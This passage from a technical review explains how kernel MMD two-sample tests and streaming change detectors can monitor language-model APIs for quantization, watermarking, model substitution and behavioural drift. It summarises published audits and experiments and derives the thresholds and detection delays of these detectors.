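Liu and colleagues proposed a more flexible remedy in 2020, a deep kernel. A neural network turns each output into features, and a Gaussian kernel compares the features. Training adjusts the network to maximise the estimated squared MMD divided by its standard deviation, a ratio that largely determines the test's power when there are many outputs. The outputs used for training must be different from those used in the test, since a flexible network can find features that separate any two samples through chance differences.

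Leman, Bozkurt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes*, adapted the idea to compare the effects of two treatments. They mixed a characteristic kernel into the learned one, with a minimum weight, so that the combined kernel stayed characteristic. They tested it on medical images altered so that the average effect was zero. For one type of chest X-ray, a fixed Gaussian kernel detected the difference 23% of the time, a Gaussian kernel with an optimised width 25%, and the deep kernel more than 99%. Optimising the width hardly helped because the difference was confined to particular parts of the image.

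In another experiment, a language model wrote texts in one of three tones, and the treatment influenced the tone. With a total sample size of 1,500, the deep kernel worked from the raw tokens and detected the difference 81% of the time in oncology notes, 45% in film reviews and 94% in clinical notes, more often than the Gaussian kernels in each case. Its advantage could be smaller over a Gaussian kernel on embeddings, because a good sentence encoder may already supply part of what the network had to learn.

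*DUAL* (2025) combines the two remedies by learning several different kernels and aggregating them. It cites a 2025 deep-kernel test for detecting machine-generated text.

Training a kernel uses up outputs that a monitor could otherwise test. A team that trains on half its outputs gains only if the learned kernel needs fewer than half as many test outputs as an untrained kernel. The training half must also contain the change, so a kernel trained on yesterday's outputs may be useless for a fault that starts today. The team could instead train the kernel in advance on changes it makes itself, such as quantizing its own model. That would leave all the new outputs for testing, but the kernel would be suited to the changes the team had thought of.

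### A general alarm or a specific one

A kernel designed for one behaviour is more sensitive to changes in that behaviour but can miss changes in others. If refusal is one of 100 equally variable directions in a general kernel's feature space, detecting the rise in the refusal rate from 10% to 15% takes about 3,500 outputs per period, compared with 680 for a kernel that registers only refusals.

The narrow kernel also depends on an accurate classifier. If the classifier mislabels 5% of refusals and 5% of other replies, the measured refusal rate rises from 14% to 18.5%, and the number of outputs needed increases to about 1,050. The permutation test still controls false alarms if the classifier stays the same in both periods.

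A narrow kernel can miss serious changes. Gao and colleagues suggest a kernel based on whether a program written by the model passes automatic tests. In their data, such a kernel would barely distinguish two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, because both nearly always failed. One, served by the company Perplexity, wrote incorrect code, while the other, which was heavily quantized, produced nonsense such as "simulation" followed by a string of exclamation marks. The Hamming kernel gave a large distance between them.

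A team can keep a general alarm as well by running both kinds of test on the same outputs. If each test has a level of 2.5%, the overall false-alarm rate stays at or below 5%, and the refusal test needs only about 820 outputs per period instead of 680. The team has to choose the behaviours before it looks at the recent outputs, because choosing a kernel to fit an oddity it has already noticed would invalidate the p-value.

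## How well has MMD detected changes in language models?

Most of the evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who altered open-weight models from 2024 in known ways and counted how often an MMD test flagged a change. Later studies have run the same test on newer models, with mixed results.

### Known changes to five models

The main experiment used Mistral 7B and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each prompt contained 100 characters of Wikipedia text in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian, with an instruction to continue the paragraph. One test compared two sets of 250 outputs, each with about ten outputs for each of 25 prompts. The models sampled at temperature 1 and generated at most 50 tokens per output.

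Gao and colleagues used each model at full precision (32 bits per weight) as the reference. They compared it with versions that used 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, and with a watermarked version. The watermark was a slight statistical preference for certain tokens that lets a provider recognise its own text. They set the significance level at 5% and estimated power from 100 simulated tests for each of ten sets of prompts.

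With the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two outputs match, the test had a median power of 77.4% across these changes, though individual results varied widely. The table gives the power for each model, first with the kernel comparing tokens and then characters.

| Model | Watermark, tokens | Watermark, characters | 4-bit, tokens | 4-bit, characters | 8-bit, tokens | 8-bit, characters |
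|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 23% | 89% | 44% | 30% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 62% | 93% | 38% | 79% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 32% | 100% | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 57% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 26% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When the test compared tokens, it nearly always detected 4-bit quantization in these five models. It detected 8-bit quantization every time in the 70B models, but in Llama 3.1 8B its detection rate was barely above its false-alarm rate. In a further run with Gemma 2 9B, it detected even 4-bit quantization only 12% of the time. The test's power on one model is therefore weak evidence of its power on another. A team that has the weights can quantize its own model and measure the power directly.

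The test had little power to detect 16-bit weights with 250 outputs, and its power rose only slowly as Gao and colleagues increased the sample to 2,500. Other tests in the comparison could reach full power against this change with enough outputs, so the weakness lies in the Hamming kernel. The change may not have been trivial, since Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, was 67% at full precision and 39% at 16 bits. Rounding to 16 bits would not normally lower accuracy so much, so something else may have differed in how the researchers generated those outputs.

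Other kernels did much worse on the remaining changes. The edit-distance kernel had a power of 11% to 19% in eight of nine combinations of model and change, and 100% in the ninth, the 4-bit version of Llama 3 70B. The exact-match kernel had a power of 3% to 6% on the Wikipedia prompts. On the programming problems it detected 4-bit quantization 77% of the time, probably because outputs repeat more often when short programs leave a model fewer ways to continue. The all-substrings kernel took so long to compute that Gao and colleagues ran only 20 simulations with it instead of 100.

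They also varied the output length from 1 to 50 tokens while keeping the number of outputs at 250. The tests that rely on exact repeats improved slightly up to five tokens and then lost most of their power. The Hamming and all-substrings kernels lost much less power.

The language of the prompts strongly affected detection for what appears to be Llama 3 8B. With only French or only Spanish prompts, the test always detected 4-bit and 8-bit quantization. With only English prompts, it detected 4-bit quantization 49% of the time and 8-bit quantization 11% of the time. Sending probe prompts in several languages costs no more than sending them all in English, and it makes a monitor less likely to miss a change because of an unlucky choice of language.

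### Tokens and characters

Many APIs return text instead of tokens, and different models divide text into tokens differently, so Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment using characters instead of tokens. For Llama 3 8B, the test's power to detect 4-bit quantization fell from 93% to 38%. They attribute such losses to the larger space of possible outputs, since 50 tokens can be about 1,000 characters long.

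The Hamming kernel compares texts position by position, which probably contributes too. If two replies differ only in that one says "large" where the other says "big", and each word is one token, their token sequences differ at one position, but every later character is shifted by two places. Unrelated texts also share many letters and spaces by chance, which adds noise.

Larger samples made up for the loss of power. With 1,250 outputs per side instead of 250, power for Llama 3 8B rose to 100% against watermarking and 4-bit quantization and to 96% against 8-bit quantization. A monitor that compares an endpoint's current outputs with its past ones could probably avoid much of the loss without larger samples by splitting both sets into tokens with the same public tokenizer, even if the model uses a different one.

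### Retrained and replaced models

Gao and colleagues also finetuned Llama 3 8B, training it further at a small learning rate on 1,000 samples of either Wikipedia text or computer code. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the Hamming test detected the change more than half the time. This held even for the model trained on code, although the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The prompts therefore do not need to match the subject of the finetuning, at least when it adjusts all of the model's weights.

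Replacing the whole model was even easier to detect. In comparisons among 13 models, five of them from OpenAI, the test detected every replacement with 100% power, even when comparing characters, except within the Llama family. The lowest power was 53%, when Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 3.1 70B. The test also detected a temperature change from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 at least 97% of the time in the three models tried. This sensitivity is useful for monitoring behavioural drift, but an auditor who wants to identify the model has to match the sampling settings exactly.

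### An audit of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. Companies commonly serve models at 16 bits, so the null hypothesis was composite, allowing an endpoint to serve either the full-precision model or the 16-bit one. They tested each endpoint against both references and rejected the null hypothesis only if both p-values were below 1%. This keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%, because if an endpoint does serve one of the two models, the test against that model rejects at most 1% of the time. Requiring both tests to reject also lowers power, because an altered model has to differ detectably from both references.

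The researchers compared characters, used about ten outputs per prompt, and repeated each test on ten samples. They flagged an endpoint if at least half of the repetitions rejected it. All the models received the Wikipedia prompts. The 8B models also received programming problems and general chat requests, and the researchers corrected for testing them three times. Each audit on one set of prompts cost at most $0.93.

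The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Perplexity's endpoints failed every repetition. Their replies seemed less varied than the reference model's. When asked to continue a text about a book of interviews, three Perplexity replies said the book was published by St. Martin's Press in 1988, while the reference replies differed. The squared MMD between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and Meta's weights was 0.03, about the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model.

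Some verdicts were less certain. For Llama 3 70B, the test rejected Amazon's endpoint in 32% of repetitions in one set of results and 58% in another, and Replicate's in 33% and 48%. Repeating the audit could easily have reversed either verdict. On the programming problems, the test also rejected the genuine full-precision Llama 3.1 8B in 10% of repetitions, ten times the intended rate. The overall test still rejected the flagged endpoints for that model far more often, at rates of 75% and 100%.

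A pass, on the other hand, did not show that an endpoint served an unaltered model. Under the audit's rules, simulated 8-bit quantization went undetected in Llama 3 8B and had only a 12% chance of detection in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 100% and 92% in the 70B models. Together.ai disclosed that it quantized models, yet all four of its endpoints passed. (Liang is a co-founder of that company. The paper states this and says that the company learned of the results only on publication.)

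Gao and colleagues then tested whether a larger distance meant a larger difference in quality. On the programming problems, squared MMD correlated moderately with the absolute difference in accuracy between two versions of a model, accounting for about 39% of the variation (R² = 0.392). The distance doesn't show which version is better. The test flagged both Groq's version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had an accuracy of 26%, and Fireworks' version, which had 68%, compared with 67% for the reference model. An alarm is therefore a reason to read some replies before deciding that users are worse off.

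The companies have changed their services since 2024, so the individual verdicts are out of date, but the problem persists. *KBF* (2026), which uses a different statistic, flagged 12 of 42 endpoints on eleven reselling platforms. Ten of the 12 were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Which tool an agent chooses

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which call software tools and may return no text for a monitor to compare. Wang and colleagues therefore applied MMD to the choice of tool. In a typical task from their AgentProv test, a model is asked to schedule a team meeting and offered four tools with identical descriptions but different names, such as "create_event" and "schedule_meeting". Any of the four would work, so the choice reflects tendencies learned in training. The researchers shuffled the order of the tools on every call, and put replies with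 no tool call in one category and malformed calls in another.

Each model received 20 such tasks, repeated 50 times, for 1,000 calls at an estimated cost of well under $1. An equal-category kernel compared choices on the same task, and a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles within tasks set the threshold at the 5% level.

The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. It also distinguished all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to versions of GPT-5.6. Gao and colleagues' text test, with 50 outputs per prompt, also scored perfectly on the open-weight models. Different models are too easy to tell apart for this comparison to show which test is more sensitive.

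Quantization was harder to detect. Neither test detected the 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. The text test detected the 4-bit versions of both models, while the tool test detected only Llama's. Each result is a single test decision, but the 8-bit results agree with the low power that Gao and colleagues found for 8-bit quantization of Llama 3.1 8B.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of tasks and the number of calls per task. With 300 calls per model, 60 tasks with five calls each distinguished 69% of the pairs, while 30 tasks with ten calls each distinguished 95%. Ten tasks with 25 calls each distinguished 99%, using only 250 calls. Much of the difference arises because the kernel compares calls only within a task. Five calls on each of 60 tasks give 600 possible comparisons, while 25 calls on each of ten tasks give 3,000. Gao and colleagues found that more prompts increased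 power, but they kept ten outputs per prompt, so their samples also grew. A monitor with a fixed budget should therefore avoid using so many prompts that each gets only a few outputs.

### When only some requests go to another model

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, reran the Hamming test and found that it had little power on smaller models and that mixing genuine outputs with those of a substitute could hide changes the test would otherwise detect. In theory, squared MMD is proportional to the square of the share of requests that go to the substitute. Wang and colleagues' data allow a check of this rule, because they sent a fraction of the requests for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 to the mini version of each model. After we subtract the value measured with no substitution, squared MMD at a 50% share is about 29% of its value at full substitution for both pairs,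 close to the predicted 25%. With 1,000 calls, the tool test raised an alarm when GPT-4o mini handled 60% of the requests, but not when it handled 50%. For GPT-5.4, the test raised an alarm at 70% but not at 60%.

The most discouraging result on current models is that the test can miss a substitution when it affects a smaller share of the outputs. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adapted the Hamming test to Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it and replaced 10% of each model's outputs with those of a closely related model, either the previous Qwen release or a lower-cost Gemma variant. With 200 outputs, the test never detected the substitution. In a second experiment on Qwen, closer to the original design with ten outputs per prompt, 50 tokens and temperature 1, the test still had zero power when 25% of the outputs came from another model.

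These figures reflect a stricter requirement as well as small samples. Mei and colleagues, who were proposing their own method, wanted no alarm for any legitimate way of serving the model. In the first experiment, they calculated a separate threshold for each of 16 to 18 configurations, which varied in temperature, repetition penalty, numerical precision and system prompt, and used the highest. The Hamming test detects temperature changes easily, so avoiding alarms for them requires a high threshold. Yet substituting another model for 10% of outputs produces only 1% of the squared MMD that a full substitution would. People monitoring behavioural drift do want to detect a new temperature or system prompt, so they can use a reference from the same endpoint and set a much lower threshold. Even then, 200 outputs would seldom be enough to detect a 10% substitution by a similar model.

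### Alarms without a change of weights

Because the Hamming test is sensitive to context, it can raise false alarms for anyone who wants to know only whether the weights have changed. Wang and colleagues also tried adding a safety policy and a set of instructions for agents to six models' prompts. The Hamming test raised an alarm for four models under each, while the tool test raised none under the policy and two under the agent instructions. In the earlier experiment with short system prompts, an MMD test on embeddings of the replies raised three alarms in 15 cases, more than the tool test but far fewer than the Hamming test.

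The two tests also disagreed on nine live endpoints on the platform OpenRouter. The Hamming test rejected eight and the tool test rejected two. Five of the nine reported more prompt tokens than the researchers had sent, which suggests a hidden system prompt. The Hamming test rejected all five, while the tool test accepted four of them. Nobody outside the companies knows which weights these endpoints served, so these results can't show which test was right.

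Long conversations have a similar effect. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, compared reference outputs from fresh conversations with the same model's replies late in a longer one. Across nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the Hamming test rejected the genuine model in 55% to 100% of repetitions, compared with 1% to 11% when both samples came from fresh conversations. The earlier turns are part of the prompt, so the test was detecting a difference in prompts. Tian also drew references from the claimed model on the same conversation history and compared embeddings instead of characters. That version of MMD detected every session in which another model had taken over. Anyone monitoring a chat service therefore has to match the conversation history of the reference and recent outputs as carefully as the questions.

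### Exact calculations on small samples

None of these experiments used a subsampled estimate. Gao and colleagues averaged over all pairs, usually with 250 outputs per sample and never with more than 10,000. Cai and colleagues followed Gao's method, and Mei and colleagues applied the same unbiased estimate to 200 outputs per sample. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which uses MMD to trace which model another was derived from, also takes 250 outputs per model. Tian reports running a standard version of the test. Wang and colleagues calculated MMD exactly from the frequency of each tool choice.

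With samples of 250 outputs, using fewer comparisons saves almost no computation. Ten outputs for each of 25 prompts give only 25 × 45 = 1,125 possible comparisons within prompts. The linear-time estimator would use 125 of them, and its noise would be three times as large as with all 1,125. If the noise is about the same with and without a change, a test with a power of 77% would drop to about 20%.

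Large samples don't require subsampling either with the Hamming and equal-category kernels, the two with the most evidence behind them. These kernels compare only frequencies, so a monitor can count them in one pass through the outputs and subtract one period's frequencies from the other's. For a million 50-token outputs per period, that takes about 100 million additions, while comparing every pair would take 2 trillion similarity calculations. The result is the exact biased estimate, which is easy to convert into the unbiased one. Each shuffle takes another pass, but the time still grows only in proportion to the number of outputs.

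Subsampling therefore matters mainly for kernels without such a short list of features, especially Gaussian kernels on embeddings. These kernels are also the natural choice for live traffic, but there is the least evidence about them. Tian's result with embeddings is for replacing the whole model, and Yang's comparison of exact and approximate MMD used synthetic vectors. Neither shows how much power a test would lose by using random features or landmarks to detect quantization, a bug that affects few requests, or any other change near the limit of detection.

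Gao and colleagues released about a million outputs from full-precision, quantized and watermarked models, along with outputs from the endpoints they audited. Anyone could convert these outputs to embeddings and use them to compare exact and approximate MMD on changes that are hard to detect.

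## What changes when the test runs continuously?

A test with a 5% level, run every hour on a model that never changes, raises an average of 1.2 false alarms a day (24 × 0.05). If the hourly tests are independent, the chance of a day without a false alarm is 0.95²⁴, or 29%. Most of the experiments on language models involved a single decision about one pair of samples, for which a 5% level is reasonable, but a monitor makes that decision thousands of times a year.

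A stricter significance level makes false alarms rare but wastes information. At 0.01%, an hourly test raises a false alarm about once in 10,000 hours, or 14 months. Suppose refusals rise from 10% to 15%. A test with 680 outputs from each period has an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% level but only a 14% chance at the 0.01% level, so the stricter hourly test takes about seven hours on average to raise an alarm. A single test on three hours' outputs would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 0.01% level. The hourly test is slower because it discards weak evidence at the end of each hour, while streaming detectors carry that evidence over.

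### Average run length and detection delay

When the test runs continuously, average run length and detection delay replace level and power. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and its alarm, and researchers usually average it over runs with no false alarm before the change. The hourly 5% test has an average run length of 20 hours, or 13,600 outputs at 680 an hour. Raising the threshold increases both the average run length and the delay.

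A detector with an average run length of 10,000 can raise a false alarm much earlier. If false alarms come at a constant rate, there is a 63% chance of one before the 10,000th observation and a 10% chance of one before the 1,000th. The rate may also vary. In *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection*, Jiang and Bodenham (2026) set four detectors to an average run length of about 500 and changed the data after 100 observations. Before the change, NEWMA had raised a false alarm in 38% to 41% of runs, while the researchers' own detector, OKAFF, had done so in 5% to 7%.

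Small false-alarm rates add up quickly when a detector runs at every observation. In *High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics* (2026), a detector scanned the last ten observations at a significance level of 0.2% each time. Within 50 observations, it had raised an alarm in 7% to 12% of the runs without a change.

A stricter guarantee limits the probability that a monitor ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs. With a limit of 5%, at least 95% of monitors on an unchanged model would never raise an alarm.

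### Detectors with a reference sample

The scan B-statistic, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the block estimator to a stream. Wang (2024) describes the procedure in *Reproduction of scan B-statistic for kernel change-point detection algorithm*. The monitor stores N blocks of W reference outputs each, along with the W most recent outputs. It computes the unbiased estimate of squared MMD between the recent block and each reference block, averages the N results, and divides by the average's standard deviation when nothing has changed. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold b.

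For a large threshold b, the average run length grows roughly as e^(b²/2), so very long run lengths require only moderately higher thresholds. With blocks of 20 outputs, the published approximation gives an average run length of about 8,100 outputs for b = 3.5 and 52,000 for b = 4. The standard deviation is harder to obtain because its formula involves six outputs at a time. Wang points out that 100 reference outputs contain more than a billion groups of six, so even this step needs subsampling.

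The difficult parameter to choose is the block length, W. Wang found that larger blocks delayed detection, but the changes tested were large, such as a shift of one standard deviation in each of ten coordinates. Detecting small changes requires long blocks. If a behaviour rises from 50% to 57%, which is an MMD of 0.1, a block of 20 outputs contains 1.4 more instances of it on average, while the chance variation is about 2.2. A block of 2,000 contains 140 more, with a chance variation of about 22.

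A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, has no window. The version in Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, takes the two latest outputs and two reference outputs, and computes the single comparison h from which the linear-time estimator is built. It then updates a running sum:

$$Z \leftarrow \max\{0,\ Z + h - \delta\}.$$

The tolerance δ makes the sum fall on average while the model is unchanged, and the reset at zero limits how far it falls. After a change with a squared MMD above δ, the sum rises on average until it crosses the threshold. In Flynn and Yoo's illustration, the variance of a normal variable quadruples after 200 observations. A classical CUSUM that is given both distributions detects the change after 12 more observations, while the kernel version, which is given neither, takes 25.

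The method takes very little compute, but it detects small changes slowly because the linear-time estimator uses so few comparisons. For a behaviour that starts at 50%, an MMD of 0.1 and a tolerance of half the squared MMD, a random-walk approximation gives a detection delay of about 225,000 outputs at an average run length of 30 million. Flynn and Yoo's proved bound for the same case is about 21 million.

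Wei and Xie's online kernel CUSUM has a similar name but is closer to the scan B-statistic. It computes the statistic for recent blocks of many lengths, up to a maximum, and uses the largest value. The user only has to choose the maximum length, but the detector still needs reference blocks.

### Detectors with a fading memory

NEWMA, which Keriven and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no separate reference sample. It keeps two running averages of random features, the sines and cosines that approximate a kernel. Both averages give exponentially less weight to older outputs, but one discounts them faster. The detector raises an alarm when the distance between the two averages is large.

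This requires little memory, but the signal of a change is temporary. Suppose the weights shrink by a factor of e every 100 outputs in one average and every 1,000 in the other. After a sudden change, the distance between the averages peaks at about 70% of the MMD after about 256 outputs. It then shrinks as the slow average catches up, falling to 5% after 3,000 outputs, so a small change that has not caused an alarm by then will probably go undetected.

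Jiang and Bodenham's OKAFF, published in September 2026, keeps one average of the outputs' feature vectors and adjusts a forgetting factor that controls how fast older outputs lose weight. After each output, it measures the squared distance between the new feature vector and the average of the earlier ones, then changes the factor by a small gradient step to reduce such distances. The factor stays close to 1 while the model is stable, which gives the average a long memory. After a change, the factor falls, so older outputs quickly lose weight, and then it recovers.

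However, OKAFF's alarm depends on the squared length of the average feature vector, which is the average similarity among the remembered outputs, rather than on a distance between two periods. Some large changes leave this number the same. If a model that refused 10% of requests began to refuse 90%, the average similarity under an equal-category kernel would be 0.82 both before and after. With a Gaussian kernel, the same happens whenever all embeddings shift by the same amount. Such a change moves the statistic only while the memory contains both old and new outputs and the forgetting factor adjusts. OKAFF is better suited to detecting changes in how varied the outputs are.

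### Keeping the whole history in buckets

*Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* (Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues, 2022) introduces MMDEW, a detector that uses neither a window nor a forgetting factor. It divides the history into buckets whose sizes are powers of two. Each bucket stores its outputs, the sum of the similarities among them, and the sum of their similarities to the outputs in each older bucket. When two buckets have the same size, the detector merges them by adding these sums. It can then compute the exact MMD between everything before a bucket boundary and everything after it without recomputing the similarities between old outputs.

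The detector would still need to compare each new output with every stored one, so the work would grow without limit. MMDEW therefore keeps only s randomly chosen outputs from each bucket of 2^s, along with the sums it has already computed. After a million outputs, it holds fewer than 200. A bucket of 1,024 outputs keeps ten, but its internal sum contains 48,128 similarities. The full sum would contain about a million, and sampling ten outputs and discarding the rest from the start would give a sum of only 100 similarities.

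The test's threshold extends Gretton and colleagues' distribution-free threshold to samples of unequal size. It corrects for the number of boundaries but not for testing again at the next output. The rule printed in the 2022 paper divides the threshold by the number of boundaries, which would make false alarms more common. A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level instead, which raises the threshold.

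### Online RFF-MMD

Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun (2025), in *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features*, combined this kind of structure with random features. After n outputs, their detector compares the last ℓ with all the earlier ones, for ℓ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to at most half of n. It raises an alarm if, for any ℓ,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell\,(n-\ell)}{n}}\;\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}\big(\text{first } n-\ell,\ \text{last } \ell\big) > \lambda_n.$$

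The square root puts all the comparisons on the same scale, because a short block produces a larger distance by chance than a long one. With 1,000 outputs, the test tries nine splits, which separate the last 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the last 256 outputs. Trying every possible split would require 999 comparisons. Little sensitivity is lost for changes in the recent half of the record, because some block contains at least half of the outputs since the change and none from before it.

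The algorithm never needs to store the outputs themselves:

1. Turn the new output into a feature vector and store it as a window with a count of 1.
2. At each boundary between windows, add up the vectors and the counts on either side, divide to get two averages, and compute the scaled distance between them.
3. If any scaled distance exceeds the threshold, raise an alarm and discard everything before that boundary.
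4. Merge windows with equal counts by adding their vectors and counts.

The boundaries do not always match the formula exactly. After seven outputs, for example, the windows hold four, two and one, so the detector can split off the last one or the last three, but not the last two. The windows take up little memory. With 1,000 random frequencies, each window stores 2,000 numbers, and a million outputs require at most about 20 windows, or 40,000 numbers.

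**The threshold.** Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun proved that the average run length is at least γ if the threshold is at least

$$\lambda = \sqrt{2} + \sqrt{2\ln\!\big(4\gamma\log_2(2\gamma)\big)}.$$

The proof bounds the chance of a false alarm in the first 2γ outputs. When nothing has changed, a single scaled distance exceeds √2 + x with probability at most e^(−x²/2), and the first 2γ outputs involve at most 2γ log₂(2γ) comparisons. The formula sets x so that these probabilities add up to at most one half. The detector therefore has at least an even chance of getting through 2γ outputs without an alarm, so the average number of outputs before a false alarm is at least γ.

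The theorem can be applied without knowing anything about the model's outputs, and it holds for any number of random features. Its proof requires only that the feature vectors have length at most 1, so a monitor could use the same threshold with the Hamming kernel by storing token frequencies at each position instead of sines and cosines.

For an average run length of 10,000 outputs, λ is about 6.6. If the record before the change is long, the square root in the stopping rule is close to √ℓ. Without noise, a drift with an MMD of 0.1 would then cross the threshold when √ℓ × 0.1 = 6.6, about 4,300 outputs after the change. Raising the average run length to 30 million makes false alarms 3,000 times rarer, but it raises λ only to about 8.0 and the delay to about 6,400 outputs, which is about 50% longer.

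These figures assume a split exactly at the change, but the actual rule allows only blocks of 4,096 or 8,192 outputs in this range. The smaller block gives a scaled distance of 6.4, just too low to detect the change, so detection has to wait until the larger block contains enough new outputs. This increases the delays to about 5,900 and 7,300 outputs.

At a million outputs a day, a run length of 30 million means about one false alarm a month, and 7,300 outputs arrive in under 11 minutes. A monitor that sends 250 probe prompts an hour would take 29 hours to collect that many. But it would average only one false alarm in almost 14 years, so its threshold could reasonably be lower.

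Thresholds from simulation are much lower than this distribution-free one. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, a normal approximation suggests that a threshold of about 3.3 is enough for a run length of 10,000. With a split at the change, the delay would then be about 1,100 outputs instead of 4,300.

**The delay.** A second theorem covers the stricter guarantee, in which the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. The threshold then has to rise slowly with n. For α = 5%, it is about 7.7 at the 10,000th output and 8.6 at the millionth. If the change comes after η outputs, then with a probability of at least 1 − α the delay is at most a constant times

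$$\frac{\ln(2\eta/\alpha)}{\mathrm{MMD}^2}.$$

The logarithm reflects how many times the detector could have raised a false alarm before the change. The theorem also requires η to be at least a multiple of this expression, since a detector without a separate reference sample has to learn what is normal from the stream. The steps of the proof lead to a constant of about 26,500 (the printed formula for it divides by a factor where it should multiply). With η = 1,000,000 and an MMD of 0.1, the guaranteed upper limit on the delay would be more than 40 million outputs. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the delay grows, but the earlier calculation is more useful for estimating its length.

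No detector could do much better in the worst case. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun proved that for any rule whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, there are changes for which, with a fixed positive probability, the delay exceeds a constant times ln(1/α)/MMD². The hard cases in the proof are distributions with only two possible values, like the refusal example. The two bounds differ by constants and by the logarithm of η.

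The delay theorem also requires a number of random features that grows as 1/MMD⁴, so the guarantee needs 16 times as many features for a drift half as large. If the unknown constant factor were 1, an MMD of 0.1 would require 10,000 features and an MMD of 0.01 would require 100 million. The time to process each output is proportional to the number of features, so the guarantee takes far more computation for small drifts, which are the reason to monitor a large stream. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Choi and Kim's result for fixed samples, that n features are enough for n outputs, suggests that the number grows at a rate closer to 1/MMD². Extra features do not lengthen the delay, so a team can use as many as its computing resources allow.

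### The detectors compared

In the table, W is the window length, N the number of reference blocks, r the number of random features and n the number of outputs so far. The figures for computational work show only how it grows with these quantities.

| Detector | What it stores | What the user sets | Separate reference sample | Work per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan B-statistic | Last W outputs, N reference blocks | Window length | Yes | NW² |
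| Flynn and Yoo's kernel CUSUM | One sum, previous output, reference pool | Tolerance | Yes | Constant |
| Wei and Xie's kernel CUSUM | Last W outputs, N reference blocks | Maximum window length | Yes | NW² |
| NEWMA | Two averages | Two forgetting factors | No | r |
| MMDEW | Buckets of sampled outputs and sums | Level | No | (log n)² |
| Online RFF-MMD | About log₂ n feature sums | Number of features | No | r log n |
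| OKAFF | One average and its derivative | Learning rate and limits on forgetting | No | r |

In practice, detectors marked "No" in the reference column still use some early outputs to set the kernel's width, and usually to simulate a threshold.

Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun compared Online RFF-MMD with the scan B-statistic, NEWMA and Wei and Xie's CUSUM. The stream began with 64 draws from a 20-dimensional normal distribution, then switched to a mixture of normals, a Laplace distribution or a uniform distribution. The two detectors that need a reference received 1,000 extra draws. With simulated thresholds and 1,000 random features, Online RFF-MMD had the shortest average delay in every case. It was also fastest when a stream of handwritten zeros switched to any other digit. With the theoretical threshold, it took longer but still detected the changes reliably, except the switch to fives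 when the guaranteed run length was 100,000.

Jiang and Bodenham's results were more mixed. The table gives average delays from one of their experiments, which again used 20-dimensional normal data. All the detectors had an average run length of about 500 and started with only 50 observations.

| Change | OKAFF | Online RFF-MMD | MMDEW | NEWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mean rises by 1 | 9.1 | 4.1 | 179 | 764 |
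| Every variance falls to 0.3 | 12.7 | 25.0 | 671 | 861 |
| Every variance rises to 2.5 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 808 |

Online RFF-MMD detected changes faster than OKAFF when the means moved, as expected of a statistic that measures distance, and OKAFF was faster when the data became less varied. MMDEW's results are hard to reconcile with those of Kalinke and colleagues, who found that it had the best balance of precision and recall on all six data sets when they allowed a long delay. But they used the true change points to choose each detector's settings for each data set, and noted that this is rarely possible in practice.

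Each newer method did best in its own inventors' comparisons. The changes tested were also large enough to detect within tens of observations, and the data contained no language-model outputs. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about drift with an MMD of 0.1 or less, for which a detector needs thousands of outputs.

### Thresholds that hit the intended run length

A threshold that is too high gives fewer false alarms than planned but delays detection unnecessarily. In *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) aimed to match the intended run length rather than guarantee a minimum.

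Their detector compares a sliding window of W recent outputs with a fixed reference sample. Successive windows share all but one output, so if one window has passed the test, the next is likely to pass as well. A constant threshold therefore gives a higher false-alarm rate at the first test than later. Cobb and colleagues correct for this with thresholds that change over the first W tests:

1. Set aside 2W − 1 randomly chosen reference outputs as a short artificial stream, and use the rest as the reference.
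2. Slide the window along this stream, and record the W estimates of squared MMD.
3. Repeat this many times with new random choices.
4. Set the first threshold so that a fraction α of the artificial streams exceed it. Remove those streams, set the second threshold so that a fraction α of the remainder exceed it, and continue.

After W tests, the threshold can stay constant. The probability of a false alarm is then about α at every output, and the average run length is 1/α.

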